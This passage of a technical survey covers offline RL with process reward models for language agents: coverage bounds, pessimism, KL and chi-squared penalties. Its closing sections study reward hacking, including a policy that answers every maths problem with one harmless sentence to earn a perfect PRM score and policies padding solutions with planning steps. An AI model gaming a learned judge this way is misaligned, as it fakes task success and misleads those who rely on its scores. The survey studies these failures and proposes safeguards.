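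Accuracy rose by 18.2 points on an adapted version of τ-bench retail (customer-service tasks), by 13.2 on a database benchmark and by 10.0 in coding. In the other five settings, the changes ranged from −1.3 to +2.6 points. Each setting had only 20 held-out tasks, and the coding verifier also gives credit for testing and checking, so part of the 10-point gain may come from that credit. Weighting still clearly mattered, since plain imitation of the same kind of log did worse than the weighted version in all eight settings and reduced coding accuracy by 8.3 points.

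### Comparing pairs of steps

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces numerical weights with comparisons. It was developed for pairs of whole responses, but the same formula works for two possible next steps after the same history s. If a⁺ is the preferred step and a⁻ the other, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β log [π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)] ).

Here π_ref is again the reference model, from before training, and σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Training raises the preferred step's probability relative to the reference and lowers the other step's.

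The PRM picks the winner of each pair. The size of the score difference is discarded, so 0.81 against 0.80 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.1, unless the developer drops close pairs. If the four attempts in the example were four possible steps, they would form four pairs of one right and one wrong step. The PRM would pick the wrong step in two of them because it overrates one wrong step.

A larger β again keeps the policy closer to the reference. The formula gives the preferred step a probability of 0.9 when the two log-ratios differ by 2.2 if β is 1, or by 22 if β is 0.1. But if one step is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, which is one reason DPO can overoptimise even on fixed data.

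Pairs of steps are also scarce in ordinary logs, because two long attempts rarely share exactly the same history and then diverge. Developers therefore often generate the second step themselves. The generated steps are new samples, even if nobody executes them.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, DPO on pairs of steps got 64.0% right on ARC, about the same as DPO on whole final responses (64.7%). But the label for each pair came from the reward of the whole conversation that followed, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs that a PRM labels step by step.

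Wang and colleagues argue that DPO on whole attempts suits long reasoning poorly, because success often depends on a few decisive words while the loss treats all of them alike. Their alternative, OREO, trains a second network V alongside the policy to estimate the future reward from each situation, less a penalty for leaving the reference. For the best possible policy, every step must satisfy

β log [π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

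This equality means that a step should become more likely if it earns a reward or leads to a better situation. OREO penalises departures from the equality, so it needs no pairs and can learn from failed attempts. A PRM score could serve as the reward r at each step, but Wang and colleagues gave a reward only at the end, for a right answer or a completed task.

A model trained with OREO completed 79.1% of ALFWorld tasks in new environments, compared with 69.4% for DPO and 68.7% for imitation of successes. On MATH, a set of competition problems, OREO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 47.5% to 52.5%, while DPO reached 49.2%. Applying the equality only to whole responses gave worse results than the standard version. In one worked problem, V fell from 0.816 to 0.385 after a wrong step. OREO thus learns its own step scorer from final outcomes, and Wang and colleagues note that PRMs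 trained on simulated continuations learn essentially the same quantity.

### Learning values from logged actions alone

Value learning can combine the good parts of different logged attempts. For example, one attempt may reach a good position and then finish poorly, while another starts badly but finishes well from the same position. Value learning trains a function Q(s, a) to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in situation s, using the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next situation.

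Standard Q-learning values the next situation by the highest Q among all possible actions there. This is dangerous with fixed data because many of those actions never appear in the log, so their Q estimates are guesses. Choosing the maximum favours guesses that are too high, and nothing in the log corrects them.

Implicit Q-learning avoids asking about unlogged actions. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, apply it in three parts:

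1. Train Q(s, a) to match r + γV(s′), where s′ is the situation that followed in the log and γ discounts later rewards.
2. Train V(s) to match Q(s, a) for logged actions, with the loss |κ − 1(d < 0)| × d², where d = Q(s, a) − V(s), κ is a setting between 0 and 1, and 1(d < 0) equals 1 when d is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Train the policy by advantage-weighted regression, with A = Q(s, a) − V(s).

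The second part replaces the maximum. If κ = 0.5, V is the average value of the logged actions. If κ = 0.9, underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, so V moves towards the value of the best logged actions. For two equally common actions with values 0 and 1, V is 0.9. V can't exceed the highest value among the logged actions, though that value may be wrong. κ controls how optimistic the values are, and β in the third part controls how far the policy moves from the log.

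A PRM score would be used as r in the first part. Q adds up rewards over the rest of the attempt, so progress scores suit it better than correctness scores or chances of success, which favour long attempts when summed.

*HarnessMDP* gives a safer way to combine the two kinds of reward, with a proof based on earlier work on reward shaping. The method keeps the true outcome reward and adds to each step the change in some function Φ of the situation, with Φ set to zero at the end. Over a complete attempt, the additions cancel except for the starting value of Φ, which no policy can affect. The best policy therefore stays the same even if Φ is a badly mistaken PRM, although learning from a limited log may still suffer.

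The protection is lost when the PRM replaces the outcome reward, and it does not apply to bonuses for particular kinds of action. For example, suppose submitting immediately earns an outcome reward of 1 and checking first earns 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking then makes checking first the best policy, even though it always fails the task.

Zhen and colleagues used environment rewards. Their agent divides a task into subtasks, acts on the current one and keeps a short written summary of progress so it doesn't have to reread its whole history. A single language model fills all three roles. It first learns to imitate expert demonstrations, which DeepSeek annotated with subtasks and summaries. It then trains on a fixed mixture of those demonstrations and attempts by the policy that imitation produced. The part that chooses subtasks learns from the environment's reward, and the part that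 acts gets a reward of 1 for a step that completes a subtask and 0 otherwise. The agent itself predicts when a subtask has ended, and Zhen and colleagues warn that errors in those predictions can bias the learned values.

With Llama-3-8B, the system completed 97.8% of ALFWorld tasks in new environments, compared with 75.4% for GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method that also used offline RL. Offline RL explains only part of the gain, because the new design already outperformed the baselines after imitation alone. Zhen and colleagues tried smaller and larger values of β, but 0.95 gave the best result. Training on mixed data also worked better than training on demonstrations alone, which suggests that the failed attempts were useful.

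### A learned scorer that chooses new actions

In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate Android phones from screenshots. They first collected 1,296 attempts at shopping tasks and 1,008 at general tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the reward by judging at each step whether the agent had completed the task. They then used these judgments to train a Q-function to score any action on any screen.

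The Q-function is a small network on top of a vision-language model. To teach that model about actions, Bai and colleagues first trained it to predict whether an action would noticeably change the screen. Without this stage, the system completed 31.9% of shopping tasks instead of 58.0%, because the Q-function's output depended too little on the action.

To train the policy, Digi-Q takes a logged screen, samples 16 possible actions from a policy that imitates the log, and scores them all. The policy being trained then copies the highest-scoring action if its Q exceeds V. Like SAPD, Digi-Q scores new actions that nobody executes, although these actions resemble the logged ones. The number of candidates helps control how far the policy moves from the data. Performance rose as Bai and colleagues increased this number from 1 to 16, but more candidates also make it more likely that an overrated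 action is among them.

Bai and colleagues then kept the Q-function fixed and compared ways of training a policy with it on the shopping tasks:

| Training method | Tasks completed | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| None (logging policy) | 25.0% | 0 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| Best of 16 sampled actions | 58.0% | 3.28 |
| REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient method | 37.5% | 7.15 |

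Advantage-weighted regression stayed closest to the data but did worse than the logging policy. Bai and colleagues attribute the result to its caution, but caution alone should leave a policy near the logging policy's 25%, so something else probably went wrong as well. The best-of-16 method moved only slightly further from the data and completed three times as many tasks, so at these distances performance depended more on what the policy copied than on how far it moved.

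On the same tasks, imitation of successful attempts reached 43.8%, and an earlier method with live interaction reached 57.3%. The same kind of automatic evaluator supplied the rewards and measured these results, so a consistent mistake in its verdicts could raise both the reward and the reported success.

### Process rewards built by rule

Step rewards can also come from robot logs. In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each recorded attempt wherever the gripper opens or closes, since this usually marks the end of a stage such as grasping or placing. They count every stage of a successful attempt as complete. For failed attempts, Qwen2.5-VL-72B judges from the first, middle and last images of each stage whether the robot achieved its goal.

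A fixed formula then turns these labels into rewards. Every step receives a small penalty, each step of a completed stage also receives an equal share of a progress reward, and the end of the stage adds a bonus or a penalty. A model supplies some of the labels, but the formula scores the individual steps. Because the shares are equal, a useless movement within a completed stage receives as much immediate reward as the movement that grasped the object.

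OGPO trains a value function on these rewards and then uses advantage-weighted regression with two safeguards. It caps each weight at 20, so that a few apparently excellent actions cannot dominate training, and it adds ordinary imitation of successful demonstrations. The amount of imitation needs tuning. On one group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, success was 92.3% when imitation made up 40% of the objective, 79.6% at 10%, and 82.8% at 70%.

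Across LIBERO, OGPO raised success from 77.1%, for a policy that had seen only a few demonstrations, to 97.1%. Imitation with the full set of demonstrations reached 96.9%, and an online RL method reached 98.0%. OGPO's advantage over full imitation was clearer when Gao and colleagues disturbed the robot or its surroundings, with average success of 81.8% for OGPO and 76.7% for imitation. When they briefly reversed the gripper command, OGPO succeeded 87.7% of the time and imitation 76.8%. All these tests were in simulation.

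### How many of these systems use a learned PRM

None of the six systems trains its policy on rewards from a PRM built from step labels. Digi-Q comes closest, because its learned Q-function scores individual newly sampled actions and those scores determine which ones the policy copies. Under a broad definition of a PRM, Digi-Q would be the only one of the six to count.

| System | Source of the reward | What the reward applies to |
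|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Learned judge (GPT-4o) | Whole conversation |
| *HarnessMDP* | Unit tests and rubrics | Finished task |
| Wang and colleagues (OREO) | Answer check or environment | Finished attempt |
| Zhen and colleagues | Environment, plus completed subtasks | Subtasks and single steps |
| Bai and colleagues (Digi-Q) | Learned judge (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Task completion, judged at each step |
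| Gao and colleagues (OGPO) | Rules, with model labels for failed attempts | Single steps |

The results therefore show that the training methods can work when the rewards are fairly reliable, but not how much PRM error they can tolerate. Value-based methods would add a second source of error. A system that fed PRM scores into implicit Q-learning would train its Q-function on another model's estimates, and the policy would then copy actions that looked good because of the combined errors. A large β limits how strongly the policy follows those errors, but it also limits the benefit of correct scores.

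## What theory guarantees about coverage, caution and reward error

Offline RL theory quantifies the trade-off that β controls between staying close to the data and pursuing high scores. A developer who knows how wrong the judge is on the logged data, and how far the policy has moved from that data, can use a short calculation to bound how much the policy's score overstates its true success.

### The coverage bound

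Suppose a developer has checked a random sample of logged trajectories against the true reward. The judge's error e on a trajectory is its score minus the true reward. The root-mean-square error, ε, is the square root of the average of e² over the log. The developer wants to know the average error on the trajectories that the trained policy will produce. Three steps lead to a limit on it:

1. As in the derivation of reward-weighted fine-tuning, let u be the trained policy's probability of a trajectory divided by its probability in the logged data. The policy's average error equals the average of u × e over the log, because u counts each trajectory as often as the policy would produce it.
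2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result, the average of u × e is at most √(average of u²) × √(average of e²).
3. The second square root is ε. Writing C for the average of u² gives

average error on the trained policy's trajectories ≤ ε√C.

C measures coverage, and a lower value means better coverage. It equals 1 if the policy reproduces the data. If the policy spreads its probability evenly over a share s of equally likely logged attempts, C is 1/s. With ε = 0.05, the limits are:

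| The policy concentrates on | C | Largest average error | Largest overstatement of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All logged attempts | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A quarter of them | 4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| One in a hundred | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first test of safe use compares the trained policy with the policy that produced the data, so it depends on how much the reward model overstates the improvement. An error that is the same for every attempt cancels in this comparison, which lowers the limit on the overstatement slightly, from ε√C to ε√(C − 1). If ε is 0.05 and C is 4, the policy has truly improved when its average score has risen by more than 0.09. If C is 100, the score has to rise by about 0.50 before the developer can be sure.

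Simple examples reach these worst cases. Suppose a log has 100 equally likely attempts, and the judge scores 99 of them exactly and one 0.5 too high. Then ε is 0.05. A policy that always copies the overrated attempt has C = 100 and an average error of 0.5.

An ε of 0.05 is also optimistic. If a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts and is wrong on a share q of the log, ε is √q, so a judge that is wrong 10% of the time has ε = 0.32. The single-step bound, ε√C, then reaches 1 at C = 10, where it is uninformative because scores and rewards both lie between 0 and 1. At the error rates that Agrawal and colleagues measured, and with PRM800K's mix of right and wrong steps, Qwen's 7B PRM would misjudge about 22% of steps, so its bound would reach 1 at C = 4.5. Errors can also add up when a method sums the scores of H steps, which raises the bound to Hε√C, with C taken at the worst-covered step.

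The bound only concerns averages, so it cannot rule out a serious failure that receives a high score. A judge can have an ε of 0.05 even if it gives a perfect score to a complete failure once in every 400 logged attempts, provided it scores all the others exactly.

### Why coverage is hard to measure for long texts

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same C as a coverage coefficient, treating a whole response as one action. For a text, u is the product of one probability ratio per token (a word or part of a word), so small differences multiply. If the average squared ratio is 1.01 at every token, C is about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. With ε = 0.05, the bound would be about 7, which is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

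Estimating C from the log is also unreliable, because rare attempts can dominate the average. Suppose the trained policy uses a trick in 1% of its attempts, and the trick appears in one in a million logged attempts. The true C is about 101. A log of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly not contain the trick, so the estimate would be 0.98, with little sign of a problem.

New samples from the trained policy would reveal the trick much sooner, and C also equals the average of u over such samples. For an agent, though, producing them means acting in the environment, which offline training was supposed to avoid. The calculation also needs the probability that the logging policy gave to each attempt, which may be unknown if the log comes from several models or partly from people.

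Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) explain in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a log can cover single steps much better than whole trajectories. For example, an ALFWorld agent can find the mug by many routes and end up in front of the microwave each time, so a new route may consist entirely of steps that are common in the log. They note that this advantage essentially disappears when a language model chooses tokens, because each situation then includes all the text so far, and different texts never lead to the same situation. An agent that rereads its whole history has the same problem. A short summary of progress, like the one Zhen and colleagues' agent keeps, might help if the policy and the judge both read only the summary.

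### What pessimism guarantees

Even with correct rewards, a learner can choose badly by trusting small samples. Suppose one action has a true value of 0.5 and appears in the log 400 times, while 20 other actions have a true value of 0 and appear once each. Rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 20 single rewards will typically be about 1.9, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average will almost certainly pick a worthless one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the choice of action depends on the same random errors that made the action look good.

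Pessimism subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with a larger penalty for more uncertain estimates. With a penalty of three standard errors, the common action's value is still about 0.35, while the best of the others falls to about −1.1. Jin and colleagues' method applies this to tasks with many steps. At each step, starting from the last, it estimates the value of each action, subtracts the penalty and chooses the action with the highest remaining value.

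The guarantee holds if the penalties are large enough to cover all the estimation errors at once, which a suitable choice achieves with high probability. The chosen policy is then at least as good as its penalised estimate. The best policy's penalised estimate can fall short of its true value by at most twice the penalties, once for the estimation error and once for the penalty itself. Since the learner chose the highest penalised values,

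loss compared with the best policy ≤ 2 × expected sum of the penalties along that policy's trajectories.

Poor data about other actions do not increase this loss. The same reasoning works for any comparison policy, so if the log covers the best policy badly but another one well, the learner does about as well as that other policy. This is what researchers mean when they say that a pessimistic learner competes with the best policy the data cover. Jin and colleagues show that, for a class of tasks with a simple linear structure, no method can improve on this one by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

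Their proof requires the logged rewards to come from the real task. If a PRM supplies the rewards, the proof still works, but it then guarantees a high PRM score and does not directly guarantee success. The penalty also shrinks as an action becomes more common in the log, so an action that appears 10,000 times gets almost no penalty even if the PRM overrates it by 0.3 every time.

The coverage bound can also relate the PRM's score to the true reward. For a policy that maximises the score, the PRM's errors can increase the loss by up to the sum of two ε√C terms, one with the trained policy's C and one with the comparison policy's C. Scoring more logged attempts with the same PRM does not remove this loss. Pessimism helps with the PRM's errors only if it also keeps the trained policy's C low.

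### KL divergence and the chi-squared alternative

Most of the training methods described earlier use KL divergence to keep a policy near its data. KL divergence is the average of log u over the trained policy's own attempts, while C is the average of u. The logarithm shrinks very large ratios, so KL divergence can be low even when C is high, although a low C does guarantee a low KL divergence.

Two policies can have the same KL divergence and very different coverage:

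| Policy | KL divergence | C | Largest average error if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly over one logged attempt in 500 | 6.2 | 500 | 0.02 |
| Uses a one-in-a-million trick half the time and otherwise follows the data | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.50 |

A judge could score every attempt exactly right except those that use the trick, which it scores 1 although their true reward is 0. Its ε would be 0.001, an excellent result in any test on logged data, but half of the second policy's attempts would be failures with perfect scores.

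Training with a KL penalty can lead to this policy. If the judge gives the trick 1 and everything else 0, the best policy at β = 0.072 uses the trick half the time. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. They define the divergence to equal (C − 1)/2, so the added term penalises the quantity in the coverage bound. With the combined penalty at the same β, the trick's probability would rise only from one in a million to about 12 in a million. For rewards between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

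This caution has a cost, because it holds back a rare attempt that really is excellent as much as one that the judge overrates.

The combined penalty leads to a small change in DPO, which trains on pairs. Huang and colleagues replace log u with u + log u for each response in the DPO loss, and clip the difference between the two responses' values. They prove that the number of pairs needed to match a comparison policy grows in proportion to that policy's C. For ordinary DPO, the number can grow with the worst C of any policy the model could represent. They also show that adding an imitation term to DPO, a common remedy, does not generally give the stronger guarantee.

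The best β depends on the comparison policy's C, which is unknown, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A default β still gives a guarantee, but the loss grows with C instead of √C. The guarantee also assumes that each preference is a noisy comparison of true rewards. If a PRM labels the preferences, the guarantee applies to whatever reward the PRM's choices reflect. Chi-squared caution can limit how far the policy shifts toward an overrated attempt, but it can't identify which attempts are overrated.

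Capping the ratios also limits C, since C can't exceed the largest value of u. But a cap on each step's ratio is much weaker than a cap on the whole trajectory's ratio, because the step ratios multiply.

### What step labels are worth

Theory does not show in general that learning from final outcomes is hopeless, so developers may not have to accept a PRM's errors to get step rewards. Jia and colleagues consider a log that records only the total reward of each trajectory. They fit a model that gives each step a reward, so that the sum over each trajectory matches its recorded total, and then use the model to label other trajectories for offline RL.

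Jia and colleagues show that if a model's step errors cancel in the logged totals, shared situations make them cancel under a different policy too. Without shared situations, a model could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate another by 0.3 and still get the total right, and a different policy might then take only the overrated step. Suppose instead that the log contains two ways to reach the microwave and two ways to continue from there, in all four combinations. If the model gets all four totals right, its errors on the two beginnings must be equal, and its error on each ending must be the same size with the opposite sign. The errors then cancel in every combination that passes through that situation.

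Ignoring logarithmic factors, the resulting error on a policy is at most of order H^1.5 × √(C/n). Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, and C is now the largest probability ratio for any single step. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome labels is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors that are powers of H.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* calculates how those factors affect the amount of data needed. With constant coverage, getting within a gap g of the best policy on an H-step task takes on the order of H⁴/g² trajectories with outcome labels, and the paper proves that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The hard case in its proof is a chain with two actions at each step and no randomness in the environment, so the extra data is needed because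 the rewards are combined into one label. The corresponding minimum with step labels is H³/g². If some method reaches that minimum, a 30-step task needs about 30 times as many trajectories with outcome labels as with step labels.

The two results do not conflict. Jia and colleagues set aside powers of H and leave removing them to further work, while the later paper shows that one of them is unavoidable. The two results also share the main assumptions that the true reward is a sum of step rewards, that the recorded outcomes are correct on average, and that the class of reward models contains the true one.

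However, the 2026 paper proves that a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories when success requires every step to be right. The hard case resembles a combination lock with H switches, and for 30 switches 2^H is about a billion. Random attempts set each switch correctly half the time, so coverage of single steps is good, but almost every recorded attempt fails and gives almost no information about which settings are right. With step labels, a learner could find the right setting of each switch after a handful of attempts. A reliable PRM could help most on tasks with something of this structure, such as proofs and long agent tasks, although real agents can often repair a mistake.

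PRMs compare less favourably when correct outcomes are available and step rewards sum to the outcome reward. Learning from outcome labels may take 30 times as many attempts, but its error shrinks as the log grows. A PRM's error on the trained policy can remain as large as ε√C however many attempts it scores.

Jia and colleagues also prove that some step scores are unsuitable as rewards even when they are exact. The advantages of any fixed policy are suitable, because their expected sum under a new policy equals that policy's true value minus the fixed policy's value. The fixed policy's value is the same for every new policy, so it can't affect which one is best. Chances of success can lead to the wrong choice when a method adds them up. In this two-step example, the fixed policy takes each route half the time, and on route B it rarely makes the right final move:

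| Route and final move | Chance of success after each step | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, either move | 0.6, then 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Route B, right move | 0.1, then 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Route A has the higher sum of chances, although it succeeds less often. A developer should therefore convert chances of success to progress before using them for value learning.

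### Good policies from bad rewards

All the bounds so far make a policy's quality depend on the accuracy of its rewards, but in some experiments the rewards hardly mattered. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods on simulated robot tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros or random numbers, or reversed them. In the hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to move forward quickly without falling, the resulting policies often did much better than both the policy that collected the data and plain imitation. In a few cases they beat policies trained on the true reward.

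Li and colleagues explain this through pessimism. In hopper, the recording ends when the robot falls. A pessimistic learner has no data about what comes next and assumes the worst, so it learns to stay where the data continue. In this task, that means staying upright, which is much of what the true reward asks for. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that it leads to a nearly optimal policy under three conditions:

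- The method is pessimistic enough.
- The data cover the best policy.
- The data have a positive bias, meaning that the policies that stay within the data and do best under the wrong reward also do well under the true one.

Expert demonstrations meet the last condition because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Data from poor policies can meet it too, if bad attempts end early. In the halfcheetah task, all attempts have the same length, and policies trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did worse than true ones on hopper and walker data collected by many different policies, since the learner could stay within those data in many ways, good and bad. Results also depended on the method, and CQL, a widely used offline method, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walker data.

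Wider data therefore lower C for more policies, which tightens the coverage bound, but they also give the learned policy more bad behaviour to choose from if the reward is wrong. Logs from language agents may not have a helpful bias. A failing ALFWorld agent can continue to the 30-step limit while a successful one stops early, so a preference for long attempts would favour failure unless the training method treats success as a lasting state. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour if the bias conflicts with what the user wants.

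The same tendency can help with safety. If the log contains only safe situations and some safe policy stays within them, a sufficiently pessimistic learner will also stay within them with high probability, whatever the rewards. Li and colleagues tested this on a safety benchmark by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and then running ordinary offline methods. The agents generally incurred low safety costs, except on tasks that involved moving in circles. A developer with a PRM could filter a log the same way, as long as something other than the PRM identifies the unsafe steps.

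Survival instinct makes learned rewards hard to evaluate. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained policies by advantage-weighted regression with the true reward, with the average reward given to every step, and with zeros:

| Task | True reward | Same reward everywhere | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 |
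| Halfcheetah, medium-quality data | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

When all rewards are equal, this method reduces to imitation, which is enough if the data already show the desired behaviour. In the maze data, the agent travels to random places, so the policy needs the reward to learn which place to reach.

Shin and colleagues then learned rewards from comparisons between recorded segments of behaviour, using preferences simulated from the true reward. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. On the halfcheetah data, their best learned reward scored 103.0, but the constant reward's result converts to about 97 on the same scale. On the maze, the best learned reward scored 86.4 while the constant reward did worse than a random policy, which is much stronger evidence that the learned reward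 helped. All these figures are averages of only three runs.

A test of a PRM on fixed data needs the same kind of control. The developer can shuffle the PRM's scores among the logged steps, train again and compare the two policies' true success. Shuffling keeps the spread of the weights but removes the information in them. If the policy does equally well with shuffled scores, the improvement came from the data or the training method, and the result provides no evidence that the PRM is accurate.

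### Low error and high regret

Conversely, an accurate judge can lead to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a low training error in a reward model does not ensure low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available one. In the example of the one-in-a-million trick, suppose the best ordinary attempts earn a true reward of 0.9, and the judge scores everything exactly except the trick, which it scores 1 instead of 0. A policy that simply maximises the score will always use the trick, so its regret is 0.9, although ε is only 0.001.

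The result is compatible with the coverage bound. If every possible attempt has some probability in the log, C can't exceed 1 divided by the smallest of those probabilities, so a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But if the rarest attempt has a probability of one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 would require an ε of 0.00005. A developer who checked 10,000 logged attempts and found no errors would still be far from establishing an ε that small.

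## How policies exploit a learned judge when they generate new samples

In frozen-judge online RL, a policy can find by chance a trick that appears in none of the logs and be rewarded for it. All the experiments below use this setting, though in some of them part of the reward comes from live feedback.

### From a rare accident to a habit

When a policy trains on its own attempts, the ones that the judge overrates become more common, so their scoring errors count for more with every update. These errors don't average out against underratings, because underrated attempts become rarer and their errors soon stop mattering.

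Even a rare trick for fooling the judge turns up quickly. Suppose a policy writes 512 attempts per update, as in some of the maths experiments below, and uses a certain trick once in 1,000 attempts. About 40% of updates will then include at least one example. If rewards double the odds of the trick ten times, it will appear in about half of all attempts. The trick also spreads faster as it becomes more common, because each update has more examples of it to reward.

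Because the judge is frozen, a trick that fools it gets the same high score however often the policy uses it. Many current methods also reward an attempt only for scoring better than other attempts at the same task. Once every attempt uses the trick and gets the same score, the policy has no score differences to learn from, so it keeps using the trick.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model served as the true reward, since people could not have scored enough answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised policies against these proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, the gain in true reward from RL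 closely followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d).

Here α describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. This β is not the penalty strength from earlier sections. When the researchers instead picked the best-scoring of n samples, the gain followed d (α − βd).

The RL formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and falls back to its starting level by 55. A developer who knew α and β could stop at the peak, but fitting them requires measuring the true reward.

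According to a summary by Tiwari and colleagues, larger reward models delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and Coste and colleagues (2024) linked overoptimisation to how far a policy's outputs had moved from the reward model's training data. Those results concern judges that score whole answers. Experiments with PRMs show the same divergence between proxy and true reward, but the fall often happens within a few updates rather than gradually, as the curve would suggest.

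### High step scores without success

The ALFWorld agent that fell from 82% to 70% success is an example of gradual decline. Choudhury fine-tuned both the policy and the PRM from Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. The PRM learned from 10,000 attempts by the policy. The training label for an action was the average final reward of the attempts that took that action in that situation. RL then trained the policy to choose actions with high PRM scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the PRM's data.

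The rising PRM score was measured on validation tasks. Holding out tasks is a standard way to check whether a policy has merely memorised its training tasks, but it can't reveal reward hacking if the same PRM scores the held-out tasks, because the PRM's errors carry over to them.

Choudhury suggests this may happen because the policy drifts too far from the PRM's training data, or because the PRM was trained on too few attempts to generalise. In his main experiment, he retrained the PRM on attempts by each new policy. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1% over three rounds. The new attempts ran in the real game, so live feedback corrected the PRM between rounds.

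In a harsher test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's 7B PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary gives scores above 0.9 for the experiment as a whole, but the detailed results support that figure clearly only for Qwen's PRM.

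The two policies found different exploits. The policy trained with Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate, flawed solutions, while the policy trained with Qwen's PRM answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward from Qwen's PRM was again the lowest step score, so this single step earned a perfect score because it contains no mistake.

To find out what Skywork's PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics:

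| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, original wording | 0.641 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of it to style. This is more convincing because, in their earlier test, rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the scores of a larger Skywork PRM. But the remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved during training. Much of it probably came from elaborate content that was still wrong. Hacking could therefore account for well over 43% of the gain.

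AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size. Almost every attempt was wrong, so the PRM was mostly scoring wrong attempts and the policy had few correct ones to learn from. The experiment is better evidence of how a policy can exploit a PRM than of what would happen to a policy that already solves many of its tasks. Tiwari and colleagues also used PRMs' internal workings to search directly for text that raises their scores, which worked easily against some PRMs and hardly at all against others.

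### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame much of the reward hacking with PRMs on a standard convention. RL usually credits an action with the sum of all the rewards that follow it. When a PRM supplies a reward at every step, a long series of agreeable steps can outweigh a serious mistake. Here are two trajectories with made-up scores, which are negative for wrong steps:

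| Trajectory | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem in three steps | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Writes four planning steps, then miscalculates | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, −0.4 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

The sum ranks the wrong trajectory first. Each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onwards, so the steps in this trajectory get credits of 2.4, 1.7, 1.0, 0.3 and −0.4. Training therefore tends to make the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. Leaving out the calculation would raise the total score to 2.8.

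Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn this behavior. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use but never calculated a value.

Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. In the second trajectory, all five steps now have a credit of −0.4. Extra planning earns nothing, and credits no longer grow with the number of steps. The method needs only a small change to existing training code, which replaces each score rᵢ with

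rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. If T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. At T = 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues used, the two trajectories in the table get totals of 0.52 and −0.40, close to their minimums.

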